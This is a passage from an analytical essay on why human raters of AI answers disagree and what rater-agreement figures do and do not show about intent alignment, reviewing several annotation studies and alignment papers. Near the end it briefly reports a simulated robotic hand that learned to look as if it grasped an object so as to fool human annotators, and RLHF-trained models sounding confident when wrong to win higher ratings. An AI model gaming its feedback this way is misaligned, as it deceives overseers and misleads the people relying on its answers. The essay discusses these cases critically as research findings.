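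Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot study and examining the disagreements. Researchers should check for design mistakes and ambiguous instructions, and find out whether clarifying the task resolves the disagreement or whether the raters' answers depend on personal judgement. In the *Safe RLHF* experiment, raters agreed more when asked about helpfulness and safety separately than when asked for one overall preference. But the low agreement among the students who judged stories shows that clearer criteria don't always help much.

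Instructions can't settle every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that annotators need a lot of latitude to decide which answers are better or safer, and warn that they may use it arbitrarily. When raters disagree over a trade-off that the instructions leave open, they are applying different standards.

### Whether a standard is part of the request

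The distinction between raters' standards and their readings of a request faces a serious objection. Someone who asks for an explanation also wants it at some length and level of difficulty. If Ana thinks the requester wants two sentences and Ben thinks they want two pages, it seems artificial to say that the two raters understand the request the same way.

The Schrödinger's cat request supports the objection. The requester says they overheard the term and aren't sure they know what it is, which gives a careful reader some idea of how technical the answer should be, even though the request doesn't specify a level. The philosopher Paul Grice described general expectations that people have in conversation, such as that a speaker will give as much information as the listener needs and no more. On this view, a rater who prefers a highly technical answer may have missed part of what the person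 asked for.

In the narrow sense, "what was asked" means the task and any requirements the requester stated. In the wide sense, it means everything that would satisfy the requester, including a length, level and tone they never mentioned. Hosking and colleagues' error list is close to the narrow sense on format and length, because an answer has a formatting error only if it breaks a requirement in the request. The list goes further on repetition, which counts as an error whether or not the requester asked the model to avoid it.

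Each cause in *Diverging Preferences* can then be classified under both senses:

| Cause | About the request in the narrow sense? | About the request in the wide sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Yes | Yes |
| Verbosity, format, complexity | Only if the requester stated a requirement | Yes, if raters disagree about what the requester would like |
| Aesthetic taste | Only if raters disagree about a style the requester named | Yes, if raters disagree about the requester's taste |
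| Safety, complying or refusing | No | Usually not, since raters may agree that the requester wants a full answer |
| Two kinds of refusal | No | Sometimes, since the requester may mind one less than the other |
| Capabilities | Sometimes, if the wording is garbled | Sometimes |
| Errors | No | Usually not, since nearly everyone wants a correct answer |

In the narrow sense, roughly a fifth of the diverging pairs involve disagreement about the request (20% in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2). In the wide sense, the share could be much larger. Verbosity appears in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The shares for each cause can't be added to get a total, because many pairs have more than one cause. The study reports that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified requests influence over 75% of disagreements. It doesn't specify exactly which causes this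 figure covers, but the figure suggests that in the wide sense the request could be involved in most disagreements.

Whether a disagreement over length or format reflects different understandings of the request depends on the raters' reasons. A rater may choose the 53-word answer about necklaces because they think the requester is in a hurry, which is a view about the requester, or because they dislike long answers. MultiPref recorded which answer raters preferred and HelpSteer2 recorded how helpful they found each one, so neither shows the raters' reasons. If all disagreements over length and format came from the raters' own tastes, the share that reflects different understandings, even in the wide sense, would stay near a fifth of all disagreements.

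Relying on the wide sense alone is also a problem because almost any dissatisfaction with an answer can then count as a misunderstanding of the request. Two raters who would describe the task in identical words would count as understanding it differently if one expected the requester to like bullet points. But the requester may have no preference about bullet points, and then there is no preference for either rater to misunderstand.

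Both senses are legitimate, but an argument has to use the same one throughout. Disagreements over length don't show that people often disagree about which task a requester set, because that claim needs evidence in the narrow sense. It is easier to show that people often disagree about what would please a requester, but that is a weaker claim.

### Asking which answer the requester would prefer

Researchers could learn more by asking raters, for every pair of answers, which one they think the requester would prefer and which one they prefer themselves. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to infer what the requester intended, but researchers can't tell from a single ranking where a rater's own taste differed from what they thought the requester would like.

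Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs of answers and personally prefer different answers in 27 of them. In 17 of those, they agree on which answer the requester would prefer, so their personal preferences probably differ because they judge by different standards. In the other ten, they disagree about what the requester would prefer.

The researchers then ask both raters to describe the task for those ten pairs. Ana and Ben describe different tasks on four pairs, and on the other six they describe the same task but disagree about the length or level the requester would want. Disagreement about the request accounts for four of the 27 cases (15%) in the narrow sense and ten (37%) in the wide sense. Each pair goes into only one group, so no case is counted twice.

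Raters in this test may assume that the requester shares their tastes, which would make differences in standards look like differences in how they read the request. Answering one question may also influence the answer to the other, so half the raters should get the questions in the opposite order. Both answers contain noise, and researchers would need to repeat some pairs and allow ties to estimate how much.

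To find out whether raters are right about which answer the requester would prefer, the researchers would have to show the requester the same two answers.

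## Studies that hold the request fixed or measure how it was read

If raters disagree because they read a request differently, telling all of them what the requester meant should remove much of the disagreement. In the earlier examples with 73% agreement, this should raise agreement to 100% if a second reading of the request is the only cause, leave it at 73% if noise or ties are the only cause, and raise it to 82% in the mixed case, where about one rater in 13 reads the request differently and everyone makes some random errors.

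### Adding context to vague requests

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with AI answers. It used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 requests from five data sets used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information (for example, a question about the best team in "the league"). It classed only 2% as ambiguous, meaning that they had several meanings (for example, "What is a transformer?").

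Three language models then wrote follow-up questions that an AI system might ask about a request, with possible answers to each. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the requester has hypertension. Others covered the requester's expertise or location, or the length and format they wanted. All three models judged that 1,881 of the requests needed more context, and these had about nine follow-up questions each. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent person. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

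Human raters compared answers from three pairs of models and could call a tie. In one setting, neither the models nor the raters saw the context. In another, only the raters saw it, and in the last, the models also saw it before answering. Three raters judged each of 100 examples per model pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 judgements.

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement on each example as the share of raters who gave the most common verdict, not as the agreement rate between two raters. A unanimous example scores 100% and a two-to-one split scores 67%. Three raters who flipped coins between two answers would average 75%, because at least two of them always match. A score can fall below 67% only when all three raters give different verdicts, which is possible because they could also choose a tie.

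The published figures allow an estimate of the ordinary agreement rate. Each model's win percentage leaves out examples without a majority verdict, and in each setting the percentages fit only one total for the examples that remain. For GPT-4o and Gemini without context, that total is 82 of 100, so the raters gave three different verdicts on the other 18. If those 18 score 33% each, the raters were unanimous on 30 examples and split two to one on 52. Two raters therefore agreed 47% of the time, counting ties as a third verdict.

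| Models compared | Measure | No context | Raters see context | Raters and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Share matching the majority | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Estimated agreement rate | 47% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Share matching the majority | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Estimated agreement rate | 39% | 48% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Share matching the majority | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
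| | Estimated agreement rate | 48% | 51% | 53% |

Agreement rose in every case, by 3 to 9 points on the study's own measure. Only the largest rise, for Claude and Llama in the last column, was statistically significant. In that column, the models had written new answers to fit the context, so the raters judged different pairs than before. The middle column is the cleaner test because only the raters' information changed.

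The three gains in the middle column average 4.1 points. If the examples are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 1 to 7 points, so context probably helped a little. The average estimated agreement rate rose from 44.6% to 50.4%, which removes only about a tenth of the disagreement. If different readings were the main cause, we would expect context to remove much more, especially as it also covered matters such as length and level, which belong to the request only in the wide sense.

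This may understate the effect of different readings. The models wrote their answers without the context, so both answers might suit the described requester badly, or each might meet some of the nine requirements and miss others. Raters would then have to weigh the requirements against each other. Clarification can also create ties. The share of majority verdicts that were ties rose from 4% to 18% for Claude and Llama and from 7% to 13% for Gemma and Jamba, though it fell slightly for GPT-4o and Gemini. If one rater calls a tie and another still sees a small difference, they now disagree even though both know what the requester wanted.

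The rating procedure could also exaggerate the effect. Raters who saw the context had to check each answer against every follow-up question before giving their overall preference. This checklist may have made them more careful or given them a shared standard, and either could raise agreement without changing how they understood the request.

Malaviya and colleagues also report agreement of 77% to 83% on examples where one answer met more of the requirements than the other. They say these figures come from human raters, but the no-context figures beside them are identical to those reported elsewhere for LLM judges, so the comparison is unreliable. Selecting only these examples would also raise agreement by itself, because it removes near-ties.

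LLM judges responded more strongly to the context. Their agreement rose significantly in all six comparisons, by 3 to 11 points, and they almost stopped declaring ties. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the LLM judges may have been systematically checking whether each answer met the stated requirements, in which case part of the gain came from having a list to check.

### Hiding part of the request

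The opposite experiment is to hide what the requester said and see whether agreement falls. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke did this in *Context Does Matter* (2024), using 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film and another recommended one. Crowdworkers judged whether each recommendation was relevant to the request and, separately, how useful it was. Three people judged each recommendation in each condition.

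| What the crowdworkers saw of the earlier conversation | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The requester's own words stating what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement by GPT-4 of what the requester wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

If the verdicts were split about evenly between yes and no, the rise in kappa for relevance from 0.53 to 0.75 means agreement rose from about 77% to 88%, so showing crowdworkers the requester's own words removed nearly half of the disagreement. This effect is much larger than the one in *Contextualized Evaluations*, but the crowdworkers who saw none of the earlier conversation often didn't know what kind of film the person wanted, whereas raters of AI answers normally see the whole request. Relevance was also a fairly simple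 yes-or-no question about whether the film matched the stated preference.

More context didn't always increase agreement. Crowdworkers rating usefulness also saw the requester's next message, and they agreed less when they saw the full conversation than when they saw part of it. Siro and colleagues attribute this to conflicting evidence. For example, a recommender might suggest a film the requester had already seen, and the requester might then say they intended to watch it. Raters could all understand the original request and still disagree about whether the recommendation was useful.

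GPT-4's statement of what the requester wanted was no better than no context, although Siro and colleagues had checked the generated texts for accuracy. This result is a reason for caution about the AI-written context in *Contextualized Evaluations*. However, the study used 40 conversations, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance, and it lacked ratings from the actual requesters to show which judgements were right.

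### Clear requests with clearly different answers

Raters can agree closely when researchers choose both the requests and the answers for clarity. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Expert annotators agreed 94% of the time.

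For 134 of the pairs, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something different. A weaker model answered the original instruction, and the other answer, often from a stronger model, responded to the similar one. For example, if someone asks how to prune roses and the better-written answer explains how to plant them, raters who understand the request should choose the plainer answer about pruning. High agreement on such pairs suggests that people can recognise what the requester asked for, even when the other answer is more appealing.

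The benchmark can't show how often people understand ordinary requests the same way. Zeng and colleagues examined every pair and modified or discarded those without an objectively better answer, which would include any pair where an unclear request made both answers reasonable. The 94% therefore reflects clear requests, large gaps between answers, and a rating question limited to whether an answer follows the instruction. In the model of a single choice, a gap of about 3.4 points would be enough to produce that figure.

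Zeng and colleagues contrast their figure with 66% in a data set called AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench. LLMBar has no ties, so MT-Bench's 81% without ties is the fairer comparison.

The study also shows that the rating instructions can matter when the request is clear. On the pairs with a similar but different instruction, GPT-4 chose the correct answer 64% of the time when the researchers only asked for the better one. When they added rules, including one to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction, this rose to 79%. The requests were the same both times, so GPT-4's errors can't all have come from unclear requests.

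### Changing the rating task instead of the request

If some requests are ambiguous enough to divide raters, those requests should tend to divide them whatever rating format is used. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. They gave each pair to two of 33 graduate students, who rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers and said how strong their preference was.

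The students disagreed by at least three points on 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The two formats mostly produced disagreement on different items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between humans and small language models was below 0.07. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every task format and group of raters, and that disagreement depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the individual item.

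They call an item "ambiguous" when its two ratings were far apart, whatever the reason. They deliberately kept the instructions generic, asking about "quality" without defining it, so raters could apply different standards. The low overlap may be partly due to chance, because only two people judged each item, and a large disagreement between two people is rare and hard to reproduce. But the overlap was higher than the roughly 0.1 to 0.15 expected from two unrelated sets of items, so some items did tend to divide people in both formats.

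Comparing each student with themselves is more informative. Counting "no preference" as a third verdict, a student's single ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison for 60% of pairs, while two different students gave the same verdict on 59% of direct comparisons. The difference is larger in weighted kappa, which penalises opposite choices more than a missing preference. It was 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students. Changing the format therefore produced almost as much disagreement as changing the person. The request stayed the same, but this isn't a pure retest because the two formats may lead people to consider different things.

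Researchers can also keep the format and clarify the rating instructions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five LLM judges score texts using written rubrics. They divided each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had another model rewrite those criteria without access to any human ratings. As a control, they made the same kind of edits to an equal number of other criteria.

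On SummEval, a data set of news summaries, the judges' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The gain over the control edits was about as large, so the judges had probably been interpreting the contested wording differently. But their scores didn't come detectably closer to those of human experts, with the rank correlation changing by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On a set of medical conversations and another of everyday dialogues, the edits didn't raise agreement enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance.

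Han and Kim explain that the model rewriting an unclear criterion had no information about which interpretation the human experts had used. Its rewrite may have led all the judges to the same wrong interpretation. Similarly, if researchers guess what a requester meant and tell every rater, agreement may rise even if the guess is wrong. The study didn't test human judges, however, and it can't rule out a small improvement in agreement with the experts.

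### Asking people how they read a text

Comparing people's written interpretations of a request is a more direct approach than clarification. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, eight information-retrieval researchers judged texts for 43 search queries, with two assigned to each query. They also wrote a short description of what they thought the searcher wanted.

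Kappa was only 0.06 on the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), and the annotators' accounts show that they read the query differently. One imagined someone who wants to know how cerebral palsy will affect a brother or sister who has it. The other imagined a searcher who already knows the medical terms and only wants to know which types of dysarthria are connected to cerebral palsy. This second annotator rejected nearly all the texts. The low agreement here does seem to come from different ideas of what the searcher was asking.

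Kappa for the earlier query about Charles de Gaulle airport was about as low as for dysarthria, but the accounts suggest a different cause. Both annotators thought the searcher wanted the distance or travel time from Paris, and they set similar requirements for the best texts. They differed over what made a text partly relevant. One accepted information about travel costs, while the other required the airport's position.

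A third source of disagreement was whether a passage had to make sense by itself. A passage might answer "do goldfish grow" but call the goldfish "it" throughout. Some annotators accepted such passages, and others rejected them because they were unclear without context. This disagreement is about what counts as an adequate text rather than what the searcher was asking.

The researchers also tested whether annotators agree more when they are told what the searcher meant. They chose three queries with low, medium and high agreement, split the annotators into two groups, and gave each group one written account of the searcher's intent. Kappa was higher for the medium-agreement query than for the low-agreement one, by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that a fixed account reduces ambiguity. But both queries had fixed accounts, so the result may only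 show that one query was easier than the other. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to compare agreement on the same query with and without the account.

Readers can also agree that a request is unclear. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a study of how AI systems ask clarifying questions, two of the researchers independently classed 80 queries as clear or ambiguous. They disagreed on four, and kappa was 0.875. For 20 ambiguous queries, both also wrote a question to ask the requester. Their wording differed, but the questions identified the same unclear item and the same possible meanings. The sample is small, and the annotators knew the project well. Readers who agree on the possible meanings may also still disagree about which one was intended, as Ana and Ben could with the two meanings of "virus".

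Different written readings also do not always conflict. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators of Reddit comments first wrote the main harmful implication they saw, then answered questions about it. One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was a punishment from God and criticised President Erdoğan. One annotator treated harm to Muslim Turks as the main implication, and the other two chose bad conduct by Erdoğan or his government. When they compared answers, they accepted all three answers as correct.

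Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments in this way. The annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement rose to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were interpretations that the other annotators considered valid but didn't share. The annotators were assessing their own disagreements, and the sample included only comments on which they had already agreed about several basic questions. Still, simply counting different descriptions would have greatly overestimated how often the annotators were in conflict.

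To connect readings with votes, researchers also need to know which answer fits which reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that states an interpretation of a question alongside each answer. Three annotators checked 172 such pairs from two data sets and judged that the interpretation fitted the answer about 90% of the time. They were unanimous on 81% to 84% of the pairs, but because most verdicts were positive, random judgments at the same rates would be unanimous on about 73% to 77%. People can probably match answers to readings, but doing so introduces further errors.

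### A design that would separate the causes

None of these studies recorded each rater's reading of a request before showing them two AI answers and then tested whether clarification changed their choice. A study that did this, and also measured noise and ties, could separate most of the causes of disagreement. It might work as follows:

1. Requesters submit real requests and, before seeing any answers, write down what they want. One sentence states the task, and another gives the length, level and tone they would like.
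2. Raters see only the request and write what they think it asks for. A random half skip this step, so that the researchers can check whether it changes later choices.
3. Raters compare two answers. A random third see only the request, another third also see the requester's sentence about the task, and the rest see both sentences.
4. Raters mark one answer as much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. They also say which answer they think the requester would prefer and what they took "better" to mean.
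5. About two weeks later, they judge some of the pairs again, with the answers in the opposite order.
6. The requesters judge the same pairs, and repeat some of them as well.

The original answers stay the same, unlike in the last setting of *Contextualized Evaluations*. The clarification comes from the requester, so raters can't all be following a researcher's wrong guess. At the end, raters should also see one another's written readings of the request and mark them as compatible or conflicting, as the annotators did for *ToxiREX*. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* already combines several of these features, and its participants could add notes explaining their choices.

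Suppose, as in the earlier mixed case, that raters who see only the request disagree with one another on 27% of pairs and with themselves on 18%. The other nine percentage points come from stable differences between raters. If adding the sentence about the task lowers disagreement between raters to 25%, and adding both sentences lowers it to 22%, while self-contradiction stays at 18%, then two of the nine points come from different readings in the narrow sense. Three come from different beliefs about the length, level or tone the requester wanted, and four from other stable differences, such as raters' own standards or knowledge.

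The remaining measurements help to identify the other causes:

| Cause | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Near-tie | Raters report weak preferences or none, and often switch on a retest |
| Carelessness | Raters report strong preferences but switch on a retest |
| Different standards | Raters agree on what the requester would prefer but keep choosing differently themselves |
| Different understanding of the rating instructions | Raters describe the request alike but give different meanings for "better" |
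| A misreading that raters share | Raters agree with one another but the requester consistently prefers the other answer, and clarification changes the raters' choices |

The study would need about 1,800 pairs of answers in each group, with two raters per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 73% to 77%. Detecting a rise to 82% would take only about 330 pairs per group. With 100 examples per setting for each pair of models, *Contextualized Evaluations* could easily miss a modest effect. A modest effect is a realistic possibility, since *Diverging Preferences* attributed 20% to 22% of diverging pairs to underspecified requests.

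Some causes would still be hard to separate, because clarifying a request can change both how raters read it and how different the answers seem. If a requester explains that they are a beginner, one answer may become clearly better to every rater, which removes a near-tie as well as any difference in how raters read the request. The strength ratings would help to reveal this, but how much of the gain in agreement to attribute to each cause would still depend partly on definitions.

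Requesters may also not know exactly what they want until they see the answers. Someone might write that they want a short explanation and then prefer the long one. If they choose the long one again two weeks later, their statement was probably incomplete, but if they switch, they may never have had a settled preference for raters to discover.

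## What the error does to arguments about intent alignment

Someone who treats a 73% agreement rate as a measure of how people read requests may conclude that intent alignment is as hard as value alignment, or that an AI system has to learn each person's meaning separately. If they then learn that much of the disagreement is noise, they may conclude that intent alignment is easy after all. None of these conclusions follows from the agreement figures, though some may be true for other reasons.

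### Three arguments from agreement figures

The arguments below are reconstructions, not quotations. Some published work comes close to one or another of them.

The argument from unsettled intentions:

1. Two raters who compare the same answers to the same request often choose differently. (The agreement figure enters here.)
2. So people often read the same request differently.
3. So a request often leaves it unsettled what the requester wants.
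4. So a system that aims at what the requester wants has no firmer target than one that aims at human values, and intent alignment is no easier than value alignment.

The argument from individual readings:

1. Two raters often choose differently. (The agreement figure enters here.)
2. So each person reads requests in their own way.
3. So there is no common reading for a system to learn.
4. So a system has to model each person, and a model of shared human values won't do instead.

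The argument from shared readings:

1. Carelessness and near-ties cause much of the disagreement.
2. Once researchers remove these, raters agree. (The agreement figure enters here, this time as a high number.)
3. So people read requests the same way.
4. So a request makes clear what the requester wants, and intent is an easy target.

All three use agreement between raters to measure how far people share a reading.

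### Whether intent is as hard a target as values

The argument from unsettled intentions fails at its second step, because near-ties, carelessness and different standards also make raters disagree. A weaker version of the step still holds, since people probably do read some requests differently. *Diverging Preferences* linked underspecified requests to about a fifth of the disagreements it sorted. But the argument's conclusion follows only if unsettled intentions are so common that aiming at intent has no advantage over aiming at values.

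The third step moves from the people who read a request to the person who wrote it. Suppose a teacher is preparing a lesson on computer security and asks an AI system to "explain how a virus spreads". Half the raters think of computers and half think of disease. The teacher knows which she means. A stranger can't tell from her request alone, but could if she added one more sentence.

The last step compares intentions with human values as targets, but the evidence is only about intentions. If split votes suggest that intentions are unsettled, they suggest the same about human values, since developers who wanted to learn values from raters would collect the same kind of votes. Some disagreements, such as the one over the insulting limerick, are evidence only that values are unsettled.

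The conclusion could still be true. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons to think that intent and values are hard to keep apart. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with:

- Instructions: what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: what the person means by those instructions.
- Revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
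- Informed preferences: what the person would want if they were rational and well informed.
- Interests: what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Even the move from instructions to intentions is difficult. King Midas got what he literally asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel writes that to avoid results like this, a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture, institutions and practices that let people understand what others leave unsaid. It may also need a robust grasp of preferences and values, because the implied meaning of a request can depend on them and some requests mention them outright, as in "do what is best for everyone". If he is right, intent alignment includes some of the work of value alignment.

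Intent alignment doesn't include all of value alignment. Gabriel names two major difficulties for a system that aims at values: deciding what values it should have and who has the right to choose them. Helping one person with a cover letter hardly raises either. A system can also understand what someone values without making those values its own goal.

Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, considers whether developers could make a very capable AI system safe by having it follow people's instructions. He now thinks this is harder than he first believed, but still probably easier than full value alignment. The advantages he lists include that developers keep control of the system, have some chance to correct mistakes, and can instruct it to be honest and to help with alignment. His case does not rely on rater agreement, so correcting the inference from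 disagreement does not affect it.

One reader replied to Herd that training a system to refuse harmful requests by reflex won't be enough as the possible harms multiply. The system would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. This is a better reason to doubt that intent and values can be separated than any figure for rater agreement, because it concerns what a system must do to follow instructions acceptably.

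### Whether a system must model each person

The argument from individual readings depends on consistent differences between people, which an agreement rate doesn't show. Retests could add evidence, since raters who repeat their own choices do seem to differ from one another. But the same pattern would appear if raters understood the request the same way and each applied a different, stable standard to the answers.

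Even when raters really do read a request differently, the difference may not come from consistent personal habits. In the earlier model with 73% agreement, 16% of raters held a second reading of each request, and it could be a different 16% every time. If so, nobody has a characteristic way of reading requests. A profile of the requester built from past conversations would then do little to predict what they mean by the next request, and a clarifying question would help more.

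*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the problems with RLHF that better methods could fix from those that are fundamental to the approach. One of the fundamental problems is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and the survey cites the agreement rates of 63% to 77% from the three early projects as evidence. On this view, developers who train one reward model on everyone's votes are using the wrong kind of model. When preferences differ, the majority wins, which may put under-represented groups at a disadvantage.

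This claim is about preferences and doesn't depend on whether raters read requests differently, so it avoids the error in the argument from individual readings. Still, the agreement rates support it less than they seem to, because agreement is 73% in two very different groups. In one group, everyone has the same preferences but chooses noisily, so the majority vote only corrects people's slips and nobody loses. In the other, 16% of raters care most about brevity, so the majority vote overrides a real preference, and it does so every time if the same people are always in the minority.

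Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Biyik and Sadigh that found distinct clusters of human feedback. This is stronger evidence for their claim, since random errors alone would rarely produce clusters. They object that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise. A developer who makes the opposite mistake, taking every disagreement as a difference between people and fitting a separate model to each rater, will build each rater's errors into that rater's model.

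Votes may not be enough to fit such models. Casper and colleagues mention a proof by Zhao and others that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context. Saravanan and colleagues' results on anonymous votes also suggest this limitation.

None of this refutes the conclusion that systems should model individual people. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate weights for each rater improved the predictions, but those weights describe what raters like rather than how they understood the requests.

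The "and not" in the conclusion is harder to defend. Suppose someone asks for "a short explanation" of a mortgage. A system that knows roughly what length people usually mean by "short" can start there and adjust when this person asks for less. Without any general knowledge, it would have to learn from each person what "short", "explanation" and most other words mean. Learning about one person therefore relies on what people have in common, although in this example that is mainly language.

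### Whether high agreement makes intent easy

The argument from shared readings relies on the same link between agreement and readings, but in the other direction. It does avoid treating noise as misunderstanding, and it may appeal to anyone who has just seen how much disagreement comes from other causes.

Its second premise is mostly true of pairs that researchers selected for clarity. On such pairs, the experts in the study by Zeng and colleagues agreed 94% of the time, as did the students who checked LLM judges for Itzhak and colleagues. On ordinary requests, some disagreement probably remains after accounting for noise, and part of it may come from raters reading the same request differently.

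Developers may also select the raters. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI chose evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Such selection can raise agreement without showing how people in general read requests. Selection probably doesn't explain the InstructGPT figures, since the unscreened held-out raters agreed with each other slightly more than the regular team did.

Shared mistakes also raise agreement. Casper and colleagues describe how annotators who must select text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or unsubstantive answers. If every rater does this, their agreement reflects a common habit. Common misconceptions could have the same effect.

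Raters can read the request differently and still agree, even without selection or shared mistakes. In the earlier model, half of them read it a second way and agreement was still 100%.

If people do share a reading of a request, it may come from a shared language and common knowledge, and needn't involve shared values. Someone who supports the death penalty and someone who wants to abolish it will both understand "write a speech in favour of the death penalty", because they both know what a speech is and which side it should take. Conversely, an English and an American vegan who agree on every moral question may read "give me a recipe for chips" differently, because "chips" means fried potato sticks to the English vegan and crisps to the American.

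So agreement about what a request means is poor evidence of agreement about what is good. Everyone understands Gabriel's example, "do what is best for everyone", but people who disagree about fairness will disagree about what it requires. To carry it out, a system has to settle questions that the meaning of the words leaves open.

The published claim closest to the argument's conclusion is an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues make in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They propose training a reward model on a user's feedback, then using that model to train an AI agent to act on the user's intentions. They assume that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Their intuition is that this can't be too difficult, because most people can learn what others intend. Machine learning has also succeeded with fuzzy concepts, such as what visually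 distinguishes a cat from a dog, when there is enough labelled data.

Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn what its user intends, but they don't call this easy, and they say the success of their research direction is not guaranteed. They don't infer the assumption from agreement between raters, so neither low nor high agreement would settle whether it is true. They also consider only one agent and one user, leaving aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine the preferences of different users. In that setting, there may be no second rater to agree or disagree with.

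They do give a reason to be careful about extending results from short requests. They write that the more complex a task is, the more details an agent needs to know about the user's intentions. Raters may all agree on what "summarise this post" means, and a system may easily learn this, but "run my company's customer service for a year" leaves hundreds of choices open.

### The requester's choice and the raters' agreement

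All three arguments have a second gap, which would remain even if raters disagreed only because they read requests differently. Agreement between two raters doesn't measure whether a system understands what the requester wants, because neither rater is the requester.

The teacher who asks about viruses means computer viruses. If half the raters are programmers, the raters disagree, even though her intention is definite. If none are programmers, they all think of disease and agree perfectly, but they are wrong. A system that can see her earlier messages about passwords and firewalls might do better than either group.

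Casper and colleagues describe a case in which Krakovna and others trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it, and the annotators couldn't tell the difference. Although their goal was clear, more annotators with the same view could have agreed with one another and still approved the wrong behaviour.

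Simple arithmetic shows how loosely agreement and accuracy are connected. Suppose that the requester prefers one answer in every pair and that two raters each choose one. Call their agreement rate g. When the raters disagree, exactly one of them matches the requester. When they agree, both match or neither does. If they agree and match on a share c of all pairs, the average rater matches the requester on

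c + (1 − g)/2

of pairs. Since c can be anything from 0 to g, the average match lies between (1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2.

| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible match with the requester | Highest possible match with the requester |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 63% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 73% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 94% | 3% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Higher agreement between raters widens the range of possible rates at which they match requesters. Rates near the bottom are unlikely in practice, because raters would have to misjudge nearly every requester in the same way. The upper limit is more useful. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the average rater can't match requesters on more than 86.5%. Low agreement therefore shows that individual raters predict requesters' choices imperfectly. It doesn't show why, and it doesn't limit how well a system with more information than the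 raters could predict those choices.

Of the early figures, the 63% from Bai and colleagues is the closest to a direct measurement, because their crowdworkers had written the requests themselves. But the sample was small, and the crowdworkers and researchers may have had different ideas of what "helpful" meant.

Requesters are also an imperfect standard. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged answers to their own requests repeated their choice 68% of the time. If each of them had a settled preference and voted for it with the same probability both times, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who knew their settled preferences perfectly would then match only 80% of their votes. The sample had ten people, so the real maximum could be quite different. Still, any test of how well a system predicts requesters' choices should include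 a retest of the requesters.

Predicting the requester's vote also isn't the same as giving them what they wanted. Casper and colleagues warn that language models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can raise their ratings. A requester who wanted the correct dose of a medicine may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A system that learned to predict only that vote would serve them badly.

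Poor accuracy alone does not show a failure of intent alignment, because under Christiano's definition a system only has to try to do what the requester wants.

### Two replies in defence of the agreement figures

Someone who still sees rater disagreement as a problem for intent alignment might reply that standards are part of intent, since a requester also wants a certain length, tone and level. If so, dismissing those disagreements as "mere standards" would leave out much of what makes intent hard to understand.

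In the wide sense of intention, this is correct when raters disagree about what the requester would like, but not when they follow their own tastes. Malaviya and colleagues gave raters context that often covered length and level, but it removed only about a tenth of their disagreement. Even if that figure understates the effect, it gives little support to the idea that uncertainty about the requester's intention, in either sense, explains most disagreement.

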